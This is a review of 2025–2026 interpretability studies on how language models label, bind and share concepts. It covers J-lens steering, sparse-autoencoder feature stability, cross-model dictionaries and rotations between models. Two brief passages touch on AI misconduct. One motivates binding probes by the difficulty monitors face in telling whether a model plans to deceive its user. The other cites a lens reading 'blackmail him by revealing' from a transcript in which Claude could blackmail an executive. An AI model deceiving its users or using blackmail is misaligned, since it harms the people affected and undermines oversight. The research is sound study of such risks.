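Work on a model that reads images shows how much a single word can miss. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked either for the country or for a fact about it. To change Canada to Australia, they replaced the part of the activation along a chosen set of token directions with the corresponding part from a run with the Australian flag.

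Doing this with only the two countries' name tokens changed nearly every answer about which country the flag belonged to. Adding other forms of the name, such as "Canadian" and its Chinese translation, gave about eight directions per country but still changed fewer than half of the answers about the capital. Five directions chosen by a different rule changed nearly all of them. That rule picks, one at a time, the token directions that best reconstruct the difference between the activation for one country and those for others. A larger set for Canada included "maple", which ranked only 116th when the researchers read the activation through the lens.

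Huang and Wang then tried seven questions on 51 pairs of countries. The larger sets of directions changed most answers but often failed to change the telephone calling code. When the researchers changed Ireland to Tunisia, the capital became Tunis and the currency code became TND, but the internet domain and the calling code did not become Tunisia's. Replacing the whole activation changed every answer, so the missing information was in the activation but outside the chosen directions.

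The successes should be read with caution because the replacement values could carry some trace of the answer. Those values came from a run in which the model was answering the same question about the other flag, and the edits covered every layer of the language part of the model, although Huang and Wang excluded the answer's own tokens when choosing directions. In a further test, they restored 35 country directions in a run with a blank grey image, and the model recovered the right capital about 85 per cent of the time. But in only 15 per cent of cases were those directions both enough to recover the answer and necessary for the original one, so the model seems to have other ways to get from a flag to a capital.

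### Tasks that ignore the label

A label can also be present during a task without affecting the result. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked its language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks.

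In other cases the model uses information that never gets a label. When Sonnet continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens. When Sonnet is asked how many characters a line has, numbers appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where Sonnet broke its lines.

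The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, translation and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, while performance on judging sentiment or grammar hardly fell. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps.

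Gurnee and colleagues conclude that J-space serves flexible reasoning and that automatic tasks bypass it. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of it. If it were, their conclusion would be true by definition. The evidence is stronger that some computations depend on the labelled directions while others that use the same information do not.

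### Who did what to whom

Even in flexible reasoning, a list of active words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words, and the lens might give the same list for both. To answer questions about them, a model has to bind each person to a sentence role, agent or patient. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether J-space contains such structure.

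Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT represent who does what to whom. They were interested in this because a monitor that reads only a list of concepts could not tell a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model. They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the grammar so that neither word order nor the passive voice revealed who was acting on whom.

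The researchers first trained probes to read a person's role in a sentence from the activation at the end of the sentence. Probes on the full residual stream were right 97.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time, and they did almost as well after the researchers removed the J-space part. Probes on J-space alone were right 57 to 59 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and probes on a random subspace of the same rank were right 59 to 64 per cent of the time. More flexible probes also performed poorly on J-space. Some grammatical labels appeared in J-space, including "Passive" and "noun", but they describe the sentence and don't identify anyone's role in it.

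The random subspace also did poorly, so we would expect a low score from most small slices of the activation. J-space therefore has no special share of this information, even though it is special for reports. The near-perfect scores, however, come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When Dawlah and colleagues tested on a pair that the probe had not seen, every source, including the full stream, scored below chance at the end of the sentence. At the person's own token, the full stream reached 59 to 64 per cent and J-space 51 to 52. The models clearly record who did what, but there is only weak evidence of a general "agent" direction that J-space could have contained.

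### Changing the answer without changing the binding

The researchers next tried to move a person from one sentence role to the other. After each sentence, the model answered the question "Who treated someone?" The researchers compared the probabilities of the two people as log-odds, which are positive when the doctor is the more probable answer.

| Sentence | Doctor's sentence role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
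|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

Averaging over word order gives +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The experimenters then push the activation along a fitted direction, once towards "agent" and once towards "patient", and measure how the gap changes:

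binding score = −(change in gap after the agent push + change in gap after the patient push) / 2

Suppose the agent push adds 2 to the log-odds in all four sentences and the patient push subtracts 2. The agent push makes the model more likely to name the doctor and the patient push makes it less likely, but the gap is still 10.25 and the score is 0. Suppose instead that the agent push adds 2 only where the doctor is the patient, and the patient push subtracts 2 only where the doctor is the agent. Each push then shrinks the gap to 8.25, and the score is 2. A positive score therefore means the effect depends on the role the person already has in the sentence.

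Any strong push might disturb the gap, so Dawlah and colleagues ran controls of equal strength. These used a random direction, a direction fitted to scrambled data, and the direction for someone absent from the sentence, such as a chef. On Gemma-3-12B, the real pushes moved the answer by +0.94 and −0.99, while a push in a random direction moved it by −0.01. But the binding score was no better than the controls in any model. On Gemma-3-27B-IT at the highest strength, it was −0.18, compared with −0.22 for the absent-person control. In Qwen, the pushes did not steer the answer in a consistent direction.

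The design makes the change in the model's answer easy to obtain, so this result separates what a model reports from what it binds less cleanly than it appears to. The researchers fitted the direction by finding which small change would most favour one name over the other in the answer. That direction is close to the difference between two J-lens vectors, so adding it should change the answer. Their formula also adds the direction to the residual stream without confining it to J-space, so the result is less specific to J-space than the probing result.

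A check on the method failed as well. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" in J-lens coordinates should have made "nurse" more likely by at least 5 percentage points, but the largest shift in any model was about half a point. Gurnee and colleagues made swaps at every position and across many layers, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited one layer at one token. As they acknowledge, their edits may have been too weak to affect the binding.

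Ablation gave a different result in one model. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's own token, then compared the drop in performance on questions about sentence roles with the drop on questions about which person fits a profession. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on sentence roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent. The extra loss on these questions was 27.5 per cent of the original margin, compared with 0.6 per cent for a random subspace, and it was similar with three versions of the lens. In Qwen, there was almost no extra loss, although the edit was about five times as large as its control.

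The result for Gemma-3-12B is inconclusive, though the count of one model in three makes it look negative. Its accuracy fell from 88 to 74 per cent, and its extra loss was 27.3 per cent, against 10.1 for the random subspace. Dawlah and colleagues reasonably set this result aside because the two kinds of question were not equally easy for the model to begin with.

Removing J-space can damage binding even though probes find little about sentence roles there. This may be because J-space holds something binding needs, such as a usable representation of the doctor, while the rest of the activation records what the doctor did. The labelled direction would then have a causal role in binding without representing the sentence role, much as a head can be necessary for addition without its output representing addition.

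### "What does this mean?"

In the Qwen replication, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed another kind of label in the lens, four Chinese tokens that roughly mean "what does this mean", "what meaning" or "this sentence". They appeared when the model read text whose type was unclear, such as crossword clues, gibberish, or a line of verse followed by an unexpected line break. In the verse example, "poem" or "song" appeared shortly afterwards. When the researchers added words that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens mostly disappeared and the genre appeared sooner.

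One experiment tested whether these directions affect the model's responses by steering against them on six prompts that contained puns, rhymes or a hint of wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explains the pun, but with the steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. Across 50 responses per prompt, the model recognised the wordplay less often, and the drop was larger than with random vectors.

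The evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent, and removing the directions had little effect, unlike steering against them. Steering at a single position did not work. Nanda thinks the tokens might reflect confusion or be a by-product of resolving the ambiguity, though his best guess is that they mark something real. He also warns that a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it may leave much of the concept in place.

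If that guess is right, the label "What does this mean" has an unusual relation to the causal role. It suggests an operation, something like working out how to take the sentence. It doesn't describe the topic of the text (eggs), the conclusion (that the remark is a pun), or what the model goes on to say. Someone who read it as an ordinary label would think the model was about to ask a question. The suggestion is useful, but the steering experiment is the only reason to believe it.

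### Better labels or no labels

Qwen's vocabulary happens to include whole Chinese phrases as tokens. Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English have the same representations but no single token to reveal them. If Nanda is right, the limitation is in the vocabulary, and a label view that allows phrases as labels can account for these representations.

Experiments with longer labels support this in part. Gurnee and colleagues used the template lens, which has vectors for whole words, on names that the tokenizer splits. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these vectors changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' opening fragments did not. Across 112 swaps, the J-lens's success rate fell sharply for concepts of more than one token, while the template lens's did not. Some token-labelled directions therefore fail because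 the concept's name takes more than one token.

Binding is harder to repair this way. Adding "black hole" to the vocabulary makes the list of concepts longer, but a list doesn't show how they relate. A label would have to include the relation, as "the doctor treated the lawyer" does. The oracle lens of Gurnee and colleagues partly achieves this. It trains one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into vectors, and rewards phrases whose vectors reconstruct the activation. On a transcript in which Claude could blackmail an executive, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". An obvious test would be to swap the doctor and the lawyer and check whether the lens's phrases swap them too. Even if they did, they would label whole thoughts, and a label theorist would still need to explain what makes the doctor in one thought the same concept as the doctor in the other. The binding results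 don't count against the label view on that narrower question, because a concept can keep its label when its role in the sentence changes.

The passage in Spanish is a more serious problem, and a better vocabulary would not remove it, because "Spanish" is already a single token. Its vector was active, and swapping it changed what the model said about the passage but not the language the model continued in. Something else in the activation must have kept the model writing Spanish. That other state presumably promotes Spanish words as a category, so a label theorist who works with categories might well label it "Spanish" too. The two would then count as the same concept, although the J-lens vector governs the model's answers about the language and the other state governs its use of the language.

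## Matching concepts between models

Two separately trained models have no common axes, so testing whether Llama and Qwen have the same concept of a dog requires first deciding which directions in the two models to compare. The obvious way is to pair directions that share a word. Experiments can then test whether the paired directions also have the same causal role.

### One model, several sets of features

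Many comparisons between models start from SAE features, so it matters how much those features depend on the particular SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

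Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the features' encoder vectors and once for their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features met both conditions, and 30 per cent did in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

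Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The partner the algorithm assigned it had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. The overlap fell as SAEs got larger, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

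The SAEs were all trained on the same language model, so the model's concepts can't have changed from one SAE to the next. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually, but they came from small regions of the activation space that did reappear.

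For example, suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each set consists of perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole region. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two SAEs share none of these directions.

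The choice of SAE can also affect a feature's causal role. Cho and colleagues found this with single-token features, where ablation had less lasting effects in the LlamaScope family of SAEs than in the other family they tested. After ablation of a LlamaScope feature, the token recovered to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. If two features from different models have the same label but different effects, the cause may therefore be a difference between the models or between the SAEs.

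### One dictionary for four models

Cosine similarity is no use for pairing features from different models, because the models have no common axes. One alternative is to compare descriptions of the features. Cho and colleagues found that 24 per cent of GPT-2's single-token features had a counterpart in Gemma with a similar machine-written description. Another alternative is to run both models on the same text and look for features whose activations rise and fall together.

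*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well the second method works. It took separately trained SAEs for four models and found each feature's best-correlated partner in another model. The median correlation was about 0.43 to 0.45. The same procedure gave 0.77 for two SAEs trained on one model from different starting weights, so variation between SAE training runs explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1.

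In their main experiment, the researchers trained one dictionary for all four models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B), so they did not have to pair features afterwards. The models split text into tokens differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token where another has "198" and "9". The researchers therefore cut the text into short stretches that end at the same point for every model, and recorded each model's activation at the end of each stretch, from a layer about 85 per cent of the way through the model.

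Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 500 in one should correspond to feature number 500 in the others. For each stretch of text, training adds up the normalised feature strengths from all four models and keeps the 128 highest of 32,768. Half of the time it uses the strengths from a single model, so that each encoder also learns to select features on its own. Each decoder then learns to rebuild its model's activation from the selected features, both with that model's own feature strengths and with those of each other model. The match therefore depends on the text the models are reading, and no step pairs features by a word they promote.

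When each model selected its features independently, the median correlation between models was 0.785. On average, all four models had 59 of their 128 selected features in common, compared with about three expected by chance. On Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, the median correlation was 0.72.

Some of this agreement comes from training, which rewards the models' encoders for selecting the same features at matching strengths. In an earlier version of the experiment, the correlation was 0.87 when training required rebuilding the other models' activations and 0.70 when it did not. Training doesn't use the features' meanings, so input descriptions provide a fairer test.

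For 100 of the features, a language model described the texts that activated them most. Ognev and colleagues kept the descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one model, about 17 per cent of the total. These averaged 0.85 across all four models, so a clear description of a feature in one model usually works in the others. The researchers then dropped the clarity requirement and tested whether features that scored well in one model also scored well in another. They did this once with a single description per feature, written from examples drawn from all four models together, and once with the clearest of four descriptions, each written for a different model.

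| Measure | What it tests | Correlation between models, joint description | Correlation, clearest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the description is specific | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Responsiveness | Whether the feature activates on what it describes | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Purity | Whether the description picks out this feature's activations from unrelated ones | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness | Whether intervening on the feature changes the described behaviour | 0.37 | 0.46 |

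The models agree closely on the first three measures, which concern what activates a feature, but much less on faithfulness, which concerns what the feature does. Part of this gap may be noise, because mostly low scores leave little real variation to correlate. Faithfulness was low for ordinary SAEs too, averaging 0.32 to 0.41 even for clear descriptions.

### What the shared features do

A more direct test in *SharedSAE* compares the thirty tokens that rise most when the researchers steer each model with its own version of a feature. Across 280 features, steered at four times their typical strong activation, the median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, where 1 would mean identical lists. For mismatched features it was 0.00. Descriptions of what activates each feature agreed across all four models for 88 of the 90 features checked, so features that activate on the same things can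 promote tokens that overlap only modestly.

The figure of 0.19 underestimates the agreement because it includes only identical strings. A feature for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Someone who treats labels as categories would count that as a match. In other cases the disagreement was real, as with features for fragments of words, which promoted incoherent lists in every model.

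This test compares the features' labels by total effect, not their whole causal roles. The intervention also came late in each model, so few layers remained for it to affect. When the researchers read the tokens through the unembedding alone, the overlap was 0.27. The last few layers therefore seem to make the four models' features less alike, although the strong steering may account for some of the difference.

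Longer passages of text gave a more favourable result. The researchers steered each model with 12 of the shared features while it continued 16 prompts, and a jury of language models judged whether the concept appeared. Steering at a feature's normal strong activation raised the share of continuations containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Doubling that strength raised the share by 30 to 42 points but made the text noticeably less coherent. Random features of the same size changed it by no more than 4 points. Features for geological strata and for text in capital letters steered all four models, while those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three.

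Ognev and colleagues also calculated Arad and colleagues' input and output scores for the shared features. The correlations between models were 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A feature that mainly detects a word in one model is somewhat more likely to do so in another, but the other model may use it to write the word instead.

In another test, the researchers encoded a text with one model, rebuilt the activation with a second model's decoder, and ran the rest of the second model. Replacing the real activation with an average one lowers the second model's predictive performance. The rebuilt activation recovered 92 to 96 per cent of that loss, and using the second model's own feature strengths recovered 95 to 97 per cent. The models' features are therefore nearly interchangeable as a record of the text. But the test measures the features' effects only in the second model,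 because the decoder and the later layers all belong to it. A feature could have quite different effects in the first model without lowering the score.

Ognev and colleagues conclude that "semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence". Their evidence supports this, although it mostly concerns descriptions of inputs. Their experiment starts with features matched by what activates them, so it leaves open whether directions matched by the word they promote would have more similar effects.

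### Pairing directions by word

Murphy and Brostow tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026). The hypothesis in the title comes from Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that as models grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Different kinds of data are like different shadows of the same world. Researchers dispute how far this convergence goes, and most of the evidence concerns activations. Murphy and Brostow asked whether models also converge in how their internal states affect their output.

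The study used J-lens vectors to match concepts between models. Each vector is already labelled with a token, so the vector for "dog" in one model pairs with the vector for "dog" in another. The study covers 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters.

The first test compares models without a map between them. For each model, Murphy and Brostow subtracted the average vector from the vectors for 1,456 words and made a table of the cosine similarities between the results. They compared the tables of models from different families using centred kernel alignment, which is about 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for proportional ones.

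| What the table compares | Agreement between model families |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors 87 per cent of the way through | 0.78 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

The unembedding alone gives a similarity of 0.64, so a large part of the similarity doesn't depend on what the layers do. To test whether the layers add something, Murphy and Brostow replaced every layer in ten of the models with random weights and kept the trained unembedding, which gave 0.57. They also removed from each table whatever the unembedding could predict, and the remainders still had a similarity of 0.54 in late layers. Removing statistics about which words occur together in text only lowered the similarity from 0.78 to 0.72, so those statistics didn't explain it either.

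These tables bear on causal role because of what a small push does. If an experimenter adds a small vector along the direction for word s, the average change in the score of another word t is proportional to

v_t · v_s / ‖v_s‖,

where v_s and v_t are the two J-lens vectors. The table of similarities is therefore also, up to differences in length, a table of side effects. If "dog" and "puppy" have similar vectors, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" too. In 19 of the models, the researchers steered towards 300 words and compared the side effects with this prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.70, so the formula holds reasonably well even for pushes that are not small.

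### Fitting the rotation

If two models have the same table of similarities, their vectors can differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection and a uniform change of scale. A researcher can fit this transformation on some words and use it to predict the second model's vectors for other words.

| Word | Vector in model A | Vector in model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
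| cat | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| elephant | (0.8, −0.6) | not used in the fit |

The fit looks for the map R that preserves lengths and angles and brings A's vectors as close as possible to B's. In other words, it minimises

‖R a_dog − b_dog‖² + ‖R a_cat − b_cat‖².

A quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x), does this perfectly. It takes A's "dog" to B's "dog" and A's "cat" to B's "cat". It also takes A's "elephant" to (0.6, 0.8), which is a prediction of B's vector for "elephant", a word not used in the fit. The prediction is right only if "elephant" has the same dot products with "dog" and "cat" in both models. In A these are 0.8 with "dog" and −0.6 with "cat", and (0.6, 0.8) has the same dot products with B's vectors.

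Now suppose someone swaps the labels "dog" and "cat" in B without changing anything inside either model. The fit has to send (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and leave (0, 1) unchanged, so it becomes a reflection, which the method allows. It sends "elephant" to (−0.8, −0.6). The cosine similarity between this vector and the earlier prediction is −0.96, so adding the new vector to B would push the model almost directly away from elephants.

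The fit therefore needs labels to pair the two models' vectors. The experiment tests whether the words' relations to one another, which reflect their effects on output, carry over to words outside the fit. The labels don't guarantee those relations, since B's vector for "elephant" could have been anywhere.

### Steering with a rotated vector

In their main test, Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words for 56 pairings of models from different families. They then took 300 other words that shared no stems with the first set. For each one, they rotated model A's vector into model B, added it to B's activations, and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They compared these changes with those caused by B's own vector for the same word.

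| Map from A to B | Rank correlation of side effects, middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map of any kind | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The unrestricted linear map can also stretch and shear the vectors, but it does only slightly better, which suggests that the models' geometries differ mostly by a rotation. The rotated vectors' effects also matched their labels. In the middle layers, these vectors made the intended word B's top prediction in 95.5 per cent of cases, compared with 98.2 per cent for B's own vectors.

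The 0.78 figure measures how well model A's geometry predicts where model B's vectors are, not the degree to which a word has the same causal role in both models. Both sets of side effects come from B, and if A's rotated vector lands close to B's own, B's later layers will respond to both in much the same way.

Murphy and Brostow also steered each model with its own vector, which bears more directly on the question. They steered 17 models towards 300 words and measured the side effects on about 2,200 others. When two models from different families were steered towards the same word, the rank correlation between their side effects was only 0.44 to 0.51. This is far above the level for shuffled words, but low enough that the side effects can still differ a lot. For example, steering towards "dog" might raise "puppy" and "leash" in one model, and "puppy" and "wolf" in another.

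The researchers repeated the test with vectors made by averaging each model's activations after texts that end in the word. The side effects of these vectors agreed better between models, at 0.62 to 0.68. A direction defined by having just read "dog" therefore has more similar effects in different models than one defined by promoting "dog". This is a problem for the label view, because the vectors that best fit its definition have roles that match less well.

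Both figures measure degrees of similarity, since representations in different models were never likely to have exactly the same role, given the holism objection. The figures also cover only the representations' effects on the output.

### Why angles depend on the coordinates

Comparing angles between J-lens vectors assumes that those angles are facts about a model. That may not be true, since we can change a network's internal coordinates without changing what it computes. Suppose we copy model A, double the first coordinate, and have every later layer halve it before using it. The copy gives the same output as A on every input.

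A perturbation of (1, 0) in A corresponds to (2, 0) in the copy. The J-lens vector for "elephant" changes from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.4, −0.6), because each unit of the first coordinate now has half the effect. The effect of the perturbation on the score of "elephant" is the dot product, which is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in A and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in the copy. But the cosine similarity between "dog" and "elephant" falls from 0.8 to about 0.55.

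In general, if M is an invertible matrix that changes the coordinates, a perturbation δ becomes Mδ and a J-lens vector v becomes M⁻ᵀv. Their pairing stays the same:

(M⁻ᵀv) · (Mδ) = v · δ.

This pairing gives the predicted increase in a given score from a given change to the model's state, so it can't depend on the coordinates we use for the state. The angle between two J-lens vectors can't be used to predict a change in output unless an experimenter uses a J-lens vector as a perturbation, and that step depends on the coordinates. Adding the copy's vector for "elephant", (0.4, −0.6), has the same effect as adding (0.2, −0.6) to the original, A, whose own vector points in a different direction. Even whether a J-lens vector is the most effective perturbation of a given length depends on how we measure length.

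Murphy and Brostow argue that normalisation rules out most such changes in real models. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a fixed length. In a stretched copy, this step would rescale different activations by different amounts, and no fixed set of weights in the next layer could undo that. They prove that for the usual kinds of normalisation, the only changes that don't alter the network's function are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, apart from a shift that doesn't affect J-lens vectors. These all preserve angles, so the angles in each model are not arbitrary, but this doesn't explain why two separately trained models would have the same ones. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models share angles because they have learned the same relations from the same world, but do not test this.

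They also made a comparison that avoids this problem. For each pair of words, they measured how much v_s · h and v_t · h vary together as the activation h changes over ordinary text. A change of coordinates doesn't affect these products, because each pairs a vector with a state. Agreement between models from different families was 0.91 in late layers, but fell to 0.58 when unembedding vectors replaced the J-lens vectors. The 0.91 is better evidence of a shared structure than the 0.78 for angles. It also depends on which states the models enter when they read, so it reflects the causes of those states as well as their effects.

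### From text to images

Models that process images provide a harder test. Qwen3-VL is the easier case among them because it was trained on images paired with text. The researchers took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a version of Llama trained only on text, and rotated it into the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images. When they added it to one half of a picture of two dogs, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half. Across many pairs of objects and four language models, it reported the new object only in the steered half 92 per cent of the time.

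We would expect the model to name the object from the label alone, so a second test tells us more about causal role. The researchers asked the model questions that did not mention the object, such as whether it was alive, had wheels or could fly. When the right answers differed for the two objects, the steered model answered as it would for a real picture of the new object 74 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without steering. Writing the new word in the prompt gave only 17 to 21 per cent, so the vector did more than suggest a name.

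Transfer to vision models trained without text was much weaker. The 19 models were image classifiers trained to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered categories. The researchers added the categories' English names afterwards, fitted rotations on nearly 600 of them, and tested 120 others that were not closely related to those used for fitting. All 437 pairings of a language model with a classifier showed some transfer in both directions. But a rotated vector from a language model had only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and the figure was 20 per cent in the other direction. The best linear map reached only 27 and 23 per cent, so restricting the map to a rotation was not the main reason for the weak transfer.

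About two thirds of that effect also appeared in closely related categories. A vector for one breed of dog, for example, might mostly promote dogs in general. The intended category ranked above all the related ones 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance. The way a classifier groups categories therefore roughly matches the way a language model does, but the two are much less similar in how they distinguish categories within a group.

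Some vision models matched language models in their activations but not in their effects. Murphy and Brostow took 14 models trained on images without category labels, then added a single layer to each and trained it to classify images. They measured how many of each category's nearest neighbours were the same in a language model, on a scale where chance gives 0. The activations scored 0.215. The J-lens vectors scored 0.140, below the 0.174 they scored when the vision models had random weights. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar effects, at least when the output layer is added later.

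One result suggests that word labels can help match things other than words. The researchers fitted rotations between four chat models on the average activations for 6,000 words, leaving out any that named a personality trait, then used the rotations to carry vectors for seven traits from one model to another. Every trait they could test moved in the right direction, and the rotated vectors had on average 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. The study used activations, not J-lens vectors, so it adds to the evidence that directions found from what a model reads are the easier ones to match.

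### Matching without shared words

All of these comparisons start from a label, or from the text a model is reading. The reverse experiment would start from effects.

Model stitching partly tests whether representations in two models play the same causal role. A learned map T transforms an activation h_A from model A, and the result is fed into the later layers of model B. Researchers train T so that B's output matches A's. This requires no word pairs, because the only test is how the combined network behaves. But *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives several reasons why success doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. The map runs in only one direction. It can use parts of A's activations that have no effect on A's own behaviour. It also needs to produce only a few activations that work in B, and these may leave out most of the variety in B's normal states. Researchers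 have even stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

Grant's own method is stricter. It learns a rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, that separates the part of the activation that matters to behaviour from the rest. It then swaps only that part between networks, in both directions:

new h_B = Q_B⁻¹ [(1 − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

The matrix D has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each of the others. Most of the networks Grant studied were small and learned to count. They read a number of symbols and had to write the same number of responses. If A has read three symbols and B has read five, B should write three responses after a successful swap. Grant found that recurrent networks trained on different number tasks can encode numbers differently, which comparing their behaviour on one task might miss.

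This is the closest existing approach to matching by causal role. But it needs a task in which the experimenter already knows what each network should do after a swap, and it matches a whole region that carries a known variable, such as the count, rather than finding which of thousands of unlabelled features correspond. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) also proposes a comparison that needs no words, based on how sensitive a network's internal state is to small changes in its input. This comparison covers what produces the state but not the state's later effects.

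We found no study that pairs the features of two language models by their effects alone and only then compares their labels, but our search was not exhaustive.

The three-word example suggests how such a study could work. Suppose we know model B's vectors p = (0, 1), q = (−1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), but not their labels. The dot product is 0 for p and q, 0.8 for p and r, and −0.6 for q and r. In model A, the dot product is 0 for "dog" and "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and "elephant", and −0.6 for "cat" and "elephant". All three numbers agree only if p is matched with "dog", q with "cat" and r with "elephant". This match uses only how pushes along each direction affect the scores within the same model. It doesn't assume that any output in A is the same word as an output in B, so we could then check it against B's labels.

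With thousands of features, many would have nearly the same pattern of effects, and the models would agree only roughly. Researchers have solved a similar problem by aligning the word vectors of two human languages without a dictionary, but those vectors record how people use words, not what a model's internal states do. For language models, the side effects of two correctly paired J-lens vectors have a rank correlation of about 0.5, and nobody has shown whether that is enough to find a vector's partner without the label.
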